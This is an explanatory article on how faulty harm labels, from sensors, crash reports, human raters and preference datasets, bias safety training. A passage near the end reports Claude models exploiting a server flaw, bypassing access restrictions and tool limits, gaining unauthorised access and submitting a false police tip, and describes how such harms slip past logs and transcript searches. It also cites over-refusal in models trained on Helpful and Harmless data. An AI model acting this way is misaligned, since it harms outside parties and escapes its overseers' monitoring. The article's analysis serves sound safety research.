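# How misreported harm labels bias AI systems trained to avoid harm

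## What a harm label is and the ways it can be wrong

Many AI systems learn what to avoid from *harm labels*, which record whether an action, an output or an episode (one complete run at a task) was harmful or broke a safety rule. Training makes the system do less of whatever the labels mark as harmful. A company training a chatbot may pay people to mark its answers as safe or unsafe, though often a second model does the marking. Labels can also come from a collision sensor on a warehouse robot, or from a log of forbidden commands on the machine a coding agent uses.

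Training responds only to the label, however, not to the harm itself. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome people care about, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy recorded in the data. For example, an annotator's rating is a proxy for whether a comment is toxic, and re-arrest is a proxy for reoffending. Decisions also affect which outcomes can be observed, since re-arrest is recorded only among defendants whom a judge released. Similarly, when a filter blocks an answer, nobody learns what the answer would have done. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one supposes that a model predicts the recorded label perfectly and considers what problems remain. A model that perfectly predicted harm labels would still miss every harm that the labels miss.

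Statisticians and epidemiologists usually call this problem outcome misclassification, and machine-learning researchers usually call it noisy labels. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) points out that the two terms correspond. Both terms imply that each case is in fact either harmful or harmless, which is disputable when raters disagree about what harm is.

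### Four routes from label to behaviour

Developers can use harm labels to train a classifier that blocks risky inputs or outputs. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a simple example, a filter called Jev that guards a small language model. In one arrangement, the filter blocks any prompt it gives a harm probability of 0.5 or more. In another, it passes prompts below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, and the filter releases it only if the answer's harm probability is below 0.5. A blocking classifier's *risk tolerance* is its threshold, the predicted probability of harm at which it starts blocking. A single system may have several thresholds, as the second arrangement does.

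Designers can also use labels to limit total recorded violations. The system maximises reward while keeping the recorded harm it causes within a set limit on average. A designer might set the risk tolerance at two recorded violations per hundred episodes. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. It built on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers train a scoring model, whose scores then guide further training. *Safe RLHF* used two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The cost model learned to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero, so a harmful answer mislabelled as safe pulls the scores of similar answers down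 towards the safe range.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead and added a parameter d to control how often harmful answers appear. An average limit lets some harmful answers through if the others score low enough. In the original paper, the average score plus d must not exceed zero, so a larger d makes the limit stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) presents the same method but requires the average score to be at most d, so a larger d makes the limit looser. The approach is still current. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several descendants, one of which replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

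Another possibility is to subtract a penalty. The system maximises

reward − λ × recorded harm,

where λ (lambda) is the price of one recorded harm. Risk tolerance here is an exchange rate, 1/λ, the amount of recorded harm that one unit of reward will buy. If finishing a task earns 1 and λ is 50, the system gains by any action that finishes one more task and adds less than a 2% chance of a recorded harm. Limits and penalties are close relatives. Dai and colleagues enforce their limit by means of a penalty, and their algorithm raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it again when there is slack. With a fixed penalty the designer chooses the price, whereas with a limit the designer chooses the quantity and training finds the price.

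The last route is a preference between two responses. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and a scoring model learns to reproduce the picks. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Dai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer complies and is the more helpful of the two, while the other refuses and is the safer. A rater who must give a single verdict has to trade one quality against the other, and the risk tolerance is the extra chance of harm at which the rater would find the two answers equally good. Nobody writes that number down. Dai and colleagues avoided the trade by having raters rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately,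 which leaves the tolerance to the limit. (In their harmlessness data the "winning" answer is the *more* harmful one. Anyone who reuses the data under the ordinary convention will train a model towards harm.)

On all four routes, the tolerance applies to recorded harm. When labels are faulty, the true level of harm that a system accepts, its *effective risk limit*, can be well above or well below the stated limit.

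### Missed harm, false alarms and the reported rate

A label with two values can go wrong in two ways. *Missed harm* is a truly harmful case labelled harmless. A *false alarm* is a harmless case labelled harmful. Two numbers describe how often these happen:

- *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of truly harmful cases that carry a harmful label. The rate of missed harm is 1 − s.
- The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of harmless cases that carry a harmful label. Epidemiologists usually quote its complement, specificity, which is 1 − f.

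Suppose a system runs 10,000 episodes, of which 200 are truly harmful. The labels have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, which seems reasonable for an automatic log.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Truly harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

The reported rate of harm (2.18%) is close to the true rate (2%), even though 80 of the 200 harmful episodes (40%) are labeled harmless and 98 of the 218 harm reports (45%) are wrong. The rates are close because the 98 false alarms roughly offset the 80 missed harms. Comparing the rates therefore doesn't reveal how many labels are wrong, and overall accuracy is no better as a check. These labels are right in 98.2% of episodes, but a broken sensor that never reported harm would be right in 98%.

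The general relation takes one step to derive. Write r for the true risk, the share of cases that are truly harmful. Harmful labels come from two places: truly harmful cases, which make up a share r of the total and receive the label at rate s, and harmless cases, which make up 1 − r and receive it at rate f. Adding the two gives s × r + f × (1 − r), and collecting the terms in r gives

**reported risk = f + (s − f) × true risk.**

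With the numbers above, the expression equals 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.02 = 0.0218. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression for disease prevalence as measured by an imperfect test.

The reported risk rises in a straight line with the true risk. Even a perfectly safe system would have a reported risk of f, here 1%, and if every episode were harmful, the reported risk would be only 60%. The reported and true risks are equal only at r = f / (f + 1 − s), which is about 2.4% in the example. Below that point the labels overstate the risk, and above it they understate it, so a true risk of 10% would be reported as 6.9%. The two agree closely in the example because its true risk of 2% happens to be near that point. Edwards and colleagues work through a case with a larger gap, a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant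 participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Adjusting for the test's estimated sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the figure to 2.4%. The standard error is larger than this estimate, so the true prevalence remains uncertain, but the example shows how a false-alarm rate of 3% can account for more than half of the positive results when a condition is rare.

A single harm report is also less likely to be correct when harm is rare. The share of harm reports that are correct is s × r divided by the reported risk, which is 55% in the example. If training reduces true harm to 20 episodes in 10,000 while s and f stay the same, the labels catch 12 harmful episodes and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten reports are wrong even though the labelling process is no worse than before. Grunau and Linn (2018) stress the same distinction for medical tests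 in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. Sensitivity and specificity describe the test, but the chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested.

The slope of the line, s − f, is *Youden's J*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 as a single measure of a test's worth. It measures how much information a label carries about true harm. At J = 1 the labels are always right. At J = 0 a harmful case is no more likely than a harmless one to be labeled harmful, so the line is flat and the reported rate is the same whatever the true risk. Below zero, a harmful case is less likely than a harmless one to be labeled harmful. In the example J is 0.59. Grunau and Linn also interpret J in a way that suits the preference route. If one harmful and one harmless response are labeled independently, the labels rank the pair correctly with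 probability s × (1 − f), or 0.594, and backwards with probability (1 − s) × f, or 0.004. Otherwise they tie. The difference between the two probabilities is J.

J weights the two error rates equally, but when harm is rare, a change in the false-alarm rate affects far more reports than an equal change in sensitivity. In the example, one extra percentage point of sensitivity adds two correct reports, while one extra point of false alarms adds 98 wrong ones. Labels with s = 0.69 and f = 0.10 would also have a J of 0.59, but the reported risk would be 11.2% and almost nine in ten reports would be wrong. It seems best to quote s and f and treat J as a summary of them.

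### Errors that depend on the case

So far s and f have been the same for every episode. Epidemiologists call this kind of error *nondifferential*, meaning that its rates depend only on whether harm occurred. Machine learning researchers call it *class-conditional noise*. *Differential* error, which they call *instance-dependent noise*, has rates that also depend on something else, such as the action, the situation, the group a person belongs to or the wording of an answer. Alexander, Lopes and colleagues explain the distinction using exposure to some cause of disease in *Sources of Systematic Error or Bias*, a teaching text from the University of North Carolina. Error in recording the disease is nondifferential if it is equally common among exposed and unexposed people. For an AI system, choosing one action over another corresponds to exposure.

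The distinction matters because training works by comparing actions. Suppose action A truly causes harm 4% of the time and action B 1% of the time. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.01 for both, the reported risks are 3.36% and 1.59%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.77, which is J times the true gap, and A looks about twice as dangerous as B instead of four times. A still ranks as more dangerous, and the order stays the same whenever the error is nondifferential and J is above zero. Alexander and colleagues note that in the special case with no false alarms, missed harm shrinks the difference between two risks but leaves their ratio unchanged, which the formula confirms.

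If the labels record only one in ten of the harms that A causes, perhaps because the rest happen outside the sensor's range, A's reported risk falls to 1.36%, below B's 1.59%. A system trained on these labels will favour A, even though it is four times as dangerous as B. Differential error can exaggerate, hide or reverse a true difference.

Measurements on *guard models*, classifiers that screen a language model's traffic, show how much Youden's J can depend on that traffic. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports J in percentage points, as the percentage of harmful prompts blocked minus the percentage of harmless prompts blocked. For two guards that read only text, J was 87 and 80 when the harmless prompts were ordinary traffic, and 22 and 71 when they were written to look suspicious. Only the harmless prompts changed, so the false-alarm rate must have risen by 65 points for the first guard and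 9 for the second. When the same material arrived through an image channel, which neither guard can read, both blocked nothing and J was zero. A single J for the first guard would mean very little without a description of the traffic used to measure it.

Such dependence is probably the normal case. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) observes that ambiguous or degraded examples naturally attract more wrong labels than clear ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) bases its correction methods on class-conditional noise but describes it as an approximation of what happens in practice. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a weaker form of the basic relation, in which each case has its own two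 error rates and the formula holds case by case. But a single straight line no longer describes all cases. An overall s and f describe only the mix of cases used to measure them, and training changes that mix because its purpose is to change what the system does.

Papers don't use these names consistently. Menon and colleagues reserve "instance-dependent" for error rates that vary from case to case but are the same for harmful and harmless cases, and call the general situation "instance- and label-dependent". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classes both class-conditional and instance-dependent noise as "noisy at random", whereas an earlier taxonomy classes error that depends on a case's features as "noisy not at random". Whatever the name, the minimum requirement is that the two error rates sum to less than 1, which is the same as J > 0. As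 Diochnos points out, one rate may then exceed a half, so labels that miss 70% of harmful cases still carry some information if they wrongly mark fewer than 30% of harmless cases as harmful.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

In epidemiology, and in most work on guard models, a positive is a finding of disease or harm, and a false positive is a false alarm. A large recent literature on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the terms the other way round. In this kind of training, an automated grader (a program or model that assigns the reward) checks each answer and approves or rejects it, and a positive is an approval. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same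 definitions. If an incorrect response is the thing to avoid, a false positive in these papers is a missed harm and a false negative is a false alarm.

| Term used here | Epidemiology | Label noise in machine learning | Automated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm, rate 1 − s | False negative | Flipped positive label | False positive |
| False alarm, rate f | False positive | Flipped negative label | False negative |
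| Nondifferential error | Nondifferential misclassification | Class-conditional noise | Random error |
| Differential error | Differential misclassification | Instance-dependent noise | Systematic error |

Misreading "false positive" and "false negative" can make a grader look better at catching wrong answers than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model grader that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. A false positive here is a wrong answer the grader accepts, so the grader catches 66.4% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones. A reader who used the medical meanings would think it catches 83.8% of wrong answers. Checking Youden's J would not expose the mistake, because it is 0.502 even if the two error rates are swapped.

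The denominator of a reported "false positive fraction" also needs checking. Grunau and Linn define two such fractions, the share of people without the disease who test positive and the share of people with a positive result who don't have the disease. In the 10,000 episodes above, the first is 1% and the second is 45%.

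## Finding where sensors and logs misreport harm

A harm becomes a label only if it sets off the sensor, the machine transmits the signal, and a record reaches the dataset before training begins. Harm can be missed at any of these steps, and harmless events can be recorded as harm. These errors are easy to overlook because a sensor applies the same rule every time, which makes its records look more trustworthy than a person's judgement. Road crashes are a good case to study because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers of automated cars to report certain crashes and has investigated how those reports come about.

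### Triggers and blind spots

Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over the mobile network. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises an investigation of the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, reports that Tesla largely receives these data only when a crash fires a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. This figure covers every make of car, and a belt tensioner can fire when the airbag doesn't, so it doesn't directly measure the share of crashes that Tesla's telemetry captures, but it suggests that the telemetry misses most of the crashes that police would record.

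Whether those omissions count as missed harm depends on what the label is supposed to mean. An airbag trigger is a reasonable detector of violent crashes, but it has very low sensitivity if harm means any collision. Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms, as when a collision sensor fires at a pothole. The error usually depends on the action too, because the way a car drives affects how hard it hits things. Suppose one driving policy has 10 severe and 20 minor crashes, and another has 5 severe and 60 minor ones over the same distance. Airbag labels would make the second policy look twice as safe, although it crashes more than twice as often.

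Legal thresholds have the same effect. NHTSA requires a report on a driverless car's crash if it caused any injury or certain property damage. For "Level 2" systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises, a crash must be reported only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The same scrape may therefore be reported for a robotaxi but not for a Level 2 car. Thresholds can also change over time. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* asks to reinstate the reporting requirement for three years "with modifications", so anyone comparing counts across the change should check the definitions first.

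Makers also differ in how they learn of crashes. Most of the Level 2 makers NHTSA questioned, other than Tesla, rely mainly on customers filing claims afterwards. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* recounts that in the first ten months of reporting, to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reports and Honda, in second place, for 90. Part of that gap must come from Tesla's telemetry, which detects crashes better and so makes Tesla look more dangerous. But NHTSA concluded that telemetry did not fully account for the difference, and it examined the circumstances of individual crashes instead of relying on counts alone.

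A blind spot is a place, an action or a kind of harm that the sensor does not cover. Most logs label unreported events "harmless" by default, so they miss harm in blind spots. This error almost necessarily depends on the action. For example, a warehouse robot that takes its risks in an aisle without cameras will have no recorded harm.

### Losing the signal or the moment

A crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Tesla receives data only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found that the company misses some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. The chance of detecting a crash may therefore rise with severity up to a point and then fall. Because crashes are also more likely to be missed where mobile coverage is poor, a policy that prefers remote roads will seem safer than it is. Labelling a car that stops sending data without explanation as "unknown"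 instead of "harmless" would partly correct these errors.

Logs can also misreport harm by covering too short a period. In a group of crashes that NHTSA analysed, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact, according to an agency notice quoted by Automotive Fleet. A log that recorded only whether Autopilot was on at the moment of impact would not show its involvement in many of these crashes. NHTSA's reporting rule therefore covers any crash in which the system was in use during the preceding 30 seconds. In 55 crashes, NHTSA judged that the driver had probably switched off automatic steering by accident. Of these, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering was switched off, so a five-second window would miss the other 12.

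A wide window produces false alarms. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It excluded 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or Autopilot was not fully engaged, 165 because another vehicle was at fault, and 131 because the evidence was indeterminate. If the harm label is meant to record crashes that Autopilot helped to cause, then the first two groups were false alarms, making up 246 of the 825 reports the agency could classify, or 30%. The false-alarm rate f would still be tiny, because it is a share of all harmless journeys. Errors from the window depend on the system's actions, because handing back control is an action that training can reward if it shifts blame away from the system.

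### Proxies such as hard braking

Crashes are rare, so developers may label a more common event, such as hard braking, as harm instead. A car that correctly brakes hard for a child who runs into the road then gets a harm label. The label also misses crashes in which the car hits an obstacle without braking, unless another sensor records the impact. In 82% of the 135 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

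Labels that count hard braking as harm can rank a dangerous driving policy above a safer one. Suppose two policies each drive 1,000 journeys. The cautious policy brakes hard on 50 and crashes on one of them. The inattentive policy brakes hard on 10 and crashes on 5, four of them without braking. The labels record 50 harms for the cautious policy and only 10 for the inattentive one, even though the inattentive policy crashes five times as often. Hard braking may still be useful for comparing two policies that respond to danger in the same way, but training is supposed to change that response.

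### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Records of human drivers' crashes are also incomplete. NHTSA's study of the economic cost of crashes in 2019 estimated that police records omit about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. A driverless fleet has sensors on every car and a legal duty to report, so its records are probably far more complete. The share of crashes missing from the records therefore depends on the kind of driver, which makes the error differential, just as it is when errors in harm labels depend on an AI system's action.

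Suppose humans and driverless cars both have 3 injury crashes per million miles. If police record 68% of the human crashes and the driverless company records all of its own, the recorded rates will be 2.04 and 3, and the driverless car will look 47% more dangerous. Researchers, including Waymo's, correct for this by dividing the police-reported human rate by the estimated share of crashes that police record, here 2.04 / 0.68 = 3. If that estimate is wrong, the comparison will still be biased. For example, if police actually missed 20% of injury crashes instead of the estimated 32%, the recorded human rate would be 2.4, the adjusted rate would be about 3.5, and an equally dangerous driverless car would appear 15% safer than a human.

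The alternative is to compare only crashes that both sets of records capture well, such as fatal ones or those in which an airbag deployed. This avoids most of the adjustment, but it leaves out minor harm, and because such crashes are rarer, it takes many more miles to detect a difference. The better choice depends on which harm is being compared, and it seems sensible to report both comparisons when there are enough miles.

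### Noisy distances and a wrong model of motion

Random error in a sensor's numerical readings can also produce unbalanced errors in behaviour. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a disc or leaving a square workspace. Their planner draws many random sequences of moves, discards those it predicts will break a constraint, and uses the best of the rest to guide the next draw. When given exact distances to the disc and the boundary, the robot came within 0.23 units of the goal and broke neither constraint.

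The researchers then added Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.35), to the distances. The paper does not specify whether 0.35 is the standard deviation or the variance, in which case the standard deviation is about 0.59. The robot stalled no closer than 3.94 units from the goal and always stayed at least 1 unit from the disc. In a separate test, the distances were exact, but the planner's model of motion had an 80% error in speed. The robot reached the goal and broke constraints in three of five runs. The planner evaluated its intended path correctly, but the robot did not follow that path.

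A probable reason for the stalling is that a plan must look safe at every step. Suppose a plan has eight steps, the true clearance is 0.35 at each one, and the distance measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.35. Each step then looks safe with probability 0.84, and the whole plan looks safe with probability 0.84⁸, or about one in four. Although the distance errors are symmetric, the resulting errors about plans are mostly false alarms. The same arithmetic applies whenever an episode is labeled harmful if even one noisy reading crosses a threshold, and the false-alarm rate grows with the length of the episode.

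Noise does not always make a system cautious. The result comes from five runs in one simple layout, and this robot could always stop instantly without breaking a constraint. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also simulated a body with momentum, using exact distances. With 1.6 units of room before the disc, the body avoided it when its stopping distance was 0.82 units and hit it when its stopping distance was 1.67. A car on a motorway is more like the body with momentum, and braking for a phantom obstacle may cause a crash.

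The experiment also shows that blind spots can make a system more cautious. The robot performed as well with distances predicted by a small neural network as with exact ones. But when the researchers trained the network on only half of the workspace, the robot stalled 3.31 units from the goal. In a log, missing data usually lead to a "harmless" label instead, so an auditor needs to know what a system assumes when it has no data.

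### Reports that arrive after training

If a harm is discovered after a dataset closes, the dataset records the event as harmless. NHTSA requires carmakers to report some crashes within one day of learning of them and others within five. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla to explain more than a hundred reports it had identified as potentially late, noting that many crashes had happened several months or more before the report. The agency also asked about service outages and faulty communication modules in cars, and referred to data sources that had failed to identify crashes as intended, so that Tesla had to go back through older data. A dataset that closed before those crashes were found would have missed them. A dataset can also keep a false alarm if an investigation clears the system after the closing date.

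Harm caused by software agents can go undiscovered for just as long, even though their developers often keep a full transcript of every action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model found a software flaw and used it to run commands on a server. Others bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a page-fetching tool. A log that listed only the requested address would presumably show the shortened link and not the real destination.

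In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip through the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A log based on those rules might well have recorded no violation. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the department found it only after Anthropic got in touch in October. The spam filter kept the harm small, but it also prevented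 a complaint that might have exposed the false tip.

Searching old transcripts helps, but the search can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator.

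The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Harmful transcripts without such signs never reached Claude, so the sensitivity of the whole search is the product of the two stages' sensitivities. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives, the search catches 81%. The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity, but that threshold was high, and Anthropic found the police tip 19 days after publishing the result. The company has since built tools that block every case in its October report. These tools are useful, but testing them on known cases doesn't show how many unknown cases they would miss.

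Late discovery causes differential error when the harm from some actions takes longer to discover than the harm from others. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain within hours, but quietly copying data from a server may never lead to a complaint. Training only on early reports would therefore push the agent towards harm that people are less likely to notice.

### Tracing one label from event to dataset

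The easiest approach is to start with a single label, such as "collision", and follow it forwards through each step. The steps' sensitivities multiply, provided that each is measured only on the harms that the previous step kept. Four steps that keep 90%, 95%, 90% and 95% of the harms they receive have a combined sensitivity of 73%, although none looks bad alone.

1. Describe the harm in words without mentioning the sensor. "The robot struck a person" will do, whereas "the bumper switch closed" has already replaced the harm with a proxy.
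2. Find the trigger and its exact setting. List harms too mild to reach it and harmless events strong enough to set it off.
3. List the places, actions and kinds of harm outside the sensor's range. Check whether missing data become "harmless", "harmful" or "unknown".
4. Find out whether the harm could disable the sensor, the power or the connection. Compare the list of machines that fell silent with the list of reports.
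5. Write down when logging starts and stops relative to the event, and what happens if the system hands over control in between.
6. Collect three dates for each recorded harm: when it happened, when someone recorded it and when the dataset closed. Long delays among the recorded harms suggest that others are still on their way.
7. Count the records before and after every transfer between systems, and account for any that disappear, including those that a spam filter or a duplicate check removes.
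8. Take some harms known from a source that does not depend on the sensor, such as insurance claims or complaints, and look for them in the dataset. Then take some harm labels from the dataset and trace them back to the event. The first search exposes missed harm and the second exposes false alarms, though estimating their rates takes a properly sized audit.
9. Beside each fault, note whether it would affect all the actions that training compares, or mainly one of them. Deal first with the faults that favour one action, since these can reverse a ranking even when they are rare.

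## Finding where human raters and automated graders misreport harm

Unlike a sensor, which applies a fixed rule, a person who labels a chatbot's answer has to interpret the rule. Two careful raters can therefore disagree, and an auditor has to decide which disagreements are errors before counting errors. Automated graders pose another problem because some respond to an answer's wording as well as its content.

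### Slips, misreadings and differences in values

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an insult to use on someone with a hairy back, and the chatbot supplies one. The company's policy counts demeaning remarks about a person's body as harm, but three raters mark the answer harmless. Ana clicked the wrong button. Ben thought the task covered only dangerous instructions, such as recipes for explosives. Carol understood the policy but thought the insult hurt nobody.

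The dataset contains the same label from all three. To tell them apart, an auditor can show the raters the answer again. Ana will probably correct her label at once. Ben will repeat his until someone points him to the relevant line of the policy. Carol will keep hers, or change it only because the job requires her to follow the policy. The test is imperfect because raters who remember their earlier labels may repeat them to be consistent. But it takes little effort and needs only a sample of disputed cases.

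Slips like Ana's affect all kinds of harm at similar rates, so they are roughly nondifferential, although tired raters presumably slip more on long conversations. Misreadings are differential because they affect some kinds of harm more than others. If half the raters share Ben's misreading, the labels will miss about half of the insults but hardly any of the recipes for explosives, and a system trained on them will learn that insults carry little penalty. In Carol's case, whether the label is wrong depends on whose judgement it is supposed to record.

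### When disagreement counts as error

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, so these data give an unusually detailed picture of disagreement. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches such as promoting a brand. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, although an honest rater who found nothing unsafe would also have used one label throughout. The remaining 104 raters produced 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

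A rating counted as unsafe if any of its 16 answers was "yes", so a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to a random 1% of questions will rate about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. A majority vote among 104 people removes nearly all such errors, because random slips rarely lead most raters to misjudge the same conversation.

Even so, the majority disagreed with trust-and-safety experts about 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. Accidental errors can explain little of this gap, since one expert's label also had to pass a check by a pool of five. Most of it must come from different readings of the task or different values.

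Which side made the errors depends on the standard used to judge the labels. Suppose the experts labelled half of the conversations unsafe. Out of every 100 conversations, the experts and the crowd would then both label 20 unsafe, the experts alone would label another 30 unsafe, and the crowd alone another 4.

| Standard | Labels being checked | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Crowd majority | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
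| Crowd majority | Experts | 20 of 24 (83%) | 30 of 76 (39%) |

By the experts' standard the crowd misses most harm, and by the crowd's standard the experts raise far too many alarms.

The traditional view is that each item has a right label and that disagreement between raters is a sign of poor data. The task is then to recover the right label by majority vote or by estimating each rater's reliability from repeated ratings. If the right label means "breaks the company's policy", the experts in DICES are well placed to give it, because they write the raters' guidelines. A rater who sincerely rejects the policy still gives the wrong answer about whether a conversation breaks it.

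Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, argue the opposite, that disagreement is often information. A majority vote can erase a minority's view, which matters when a remark insults that minority. To test whether background shapes labels, they divide the agreement within a group of raters by that group's agreement with everyone else. A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. They then shuffle the raters' demographic details many times, keeping the ratings fixed, and count how often a shuffled result is as extreme as the real one. Rating errors unrelated to background would give similar results before and after shuffling.

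A significant result is therefore evidence that slips don't explain all the disagreement, but it doesn't distinguish Ben from Carol. A group could share a misreading, perhaps because its members have the same first language. The lack of a group pattern doesn't show that disagreement is error either, since people of the same age, sex and race often have different values. Results also depend on how agreement is measured. In DICES, Latine raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other groups on one measure, while White raters did so on two others. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and poor items.

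It seems best to settle the question by writing down what the label is for, because the rates s and f have no meaning until someone decides this. If the label records breaches of a policy, misreadings and differences in values both count as errors. If it records whether the people affected would find something harmful, only slips and misreadings are errors, and a conversation that 40% of those people call unsafe should be labeled 40%, perhaps broken down by group.

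### Labels that meant "the safer of two"

Raters can follow their instructions and still produce wrong harm labels if a later user of the data assumes they answered a different question. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a well-documented example. For its harmless part, crowdworkers tried to get harmful responses from a model, then picked the more harmful of two responses. The dataset records the less harmful one as "chosen". Anthropic deliberately didn't define harm for the workers.

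Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 400 conversations to develop categories and then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations, about 4,200 in all. They accepted the crowdworkers' ideas of harm and checked only how the model dealt with the request. In 11.8% of cases it declined or explained the danger. In 44.5% it was harmless only because it failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. In the other 43.7% the chosen response was itself harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse. One author labelled each conversation once, so the figures include an unknown number of slips. (The 43.7% is a share of the responses labelled harmless, so it is not the rate of missed harm.)

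To see what models learn from these labels, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on them. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful part alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, and some of these apologised for not understanding the question. One might expect this when so many chosen responses are failures. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some confused apologies as refusals.

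The unwanted refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The same model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the harmless part of the data, where most prompts are hostile, than in the helpful part. When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. Pythia, another of the models, refused about as often as before.

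PKU-SafeRLHF, another widely used preference dataset, has the same problem on a larger scale. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) filtered it for pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged every response in 43,452 pairs and rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. The annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and usually both were unsafe. The paper also filtered 49,388 pairs from Helpful and Harmless. There, GPT-4o-mini rated 87.2% of the *rejected* responses safe, because "rejected" often meant less helpful. The filtering kept only 11.8% of all the pairs.

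The published totals are enough to work out how the pairs divide:

| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful and Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
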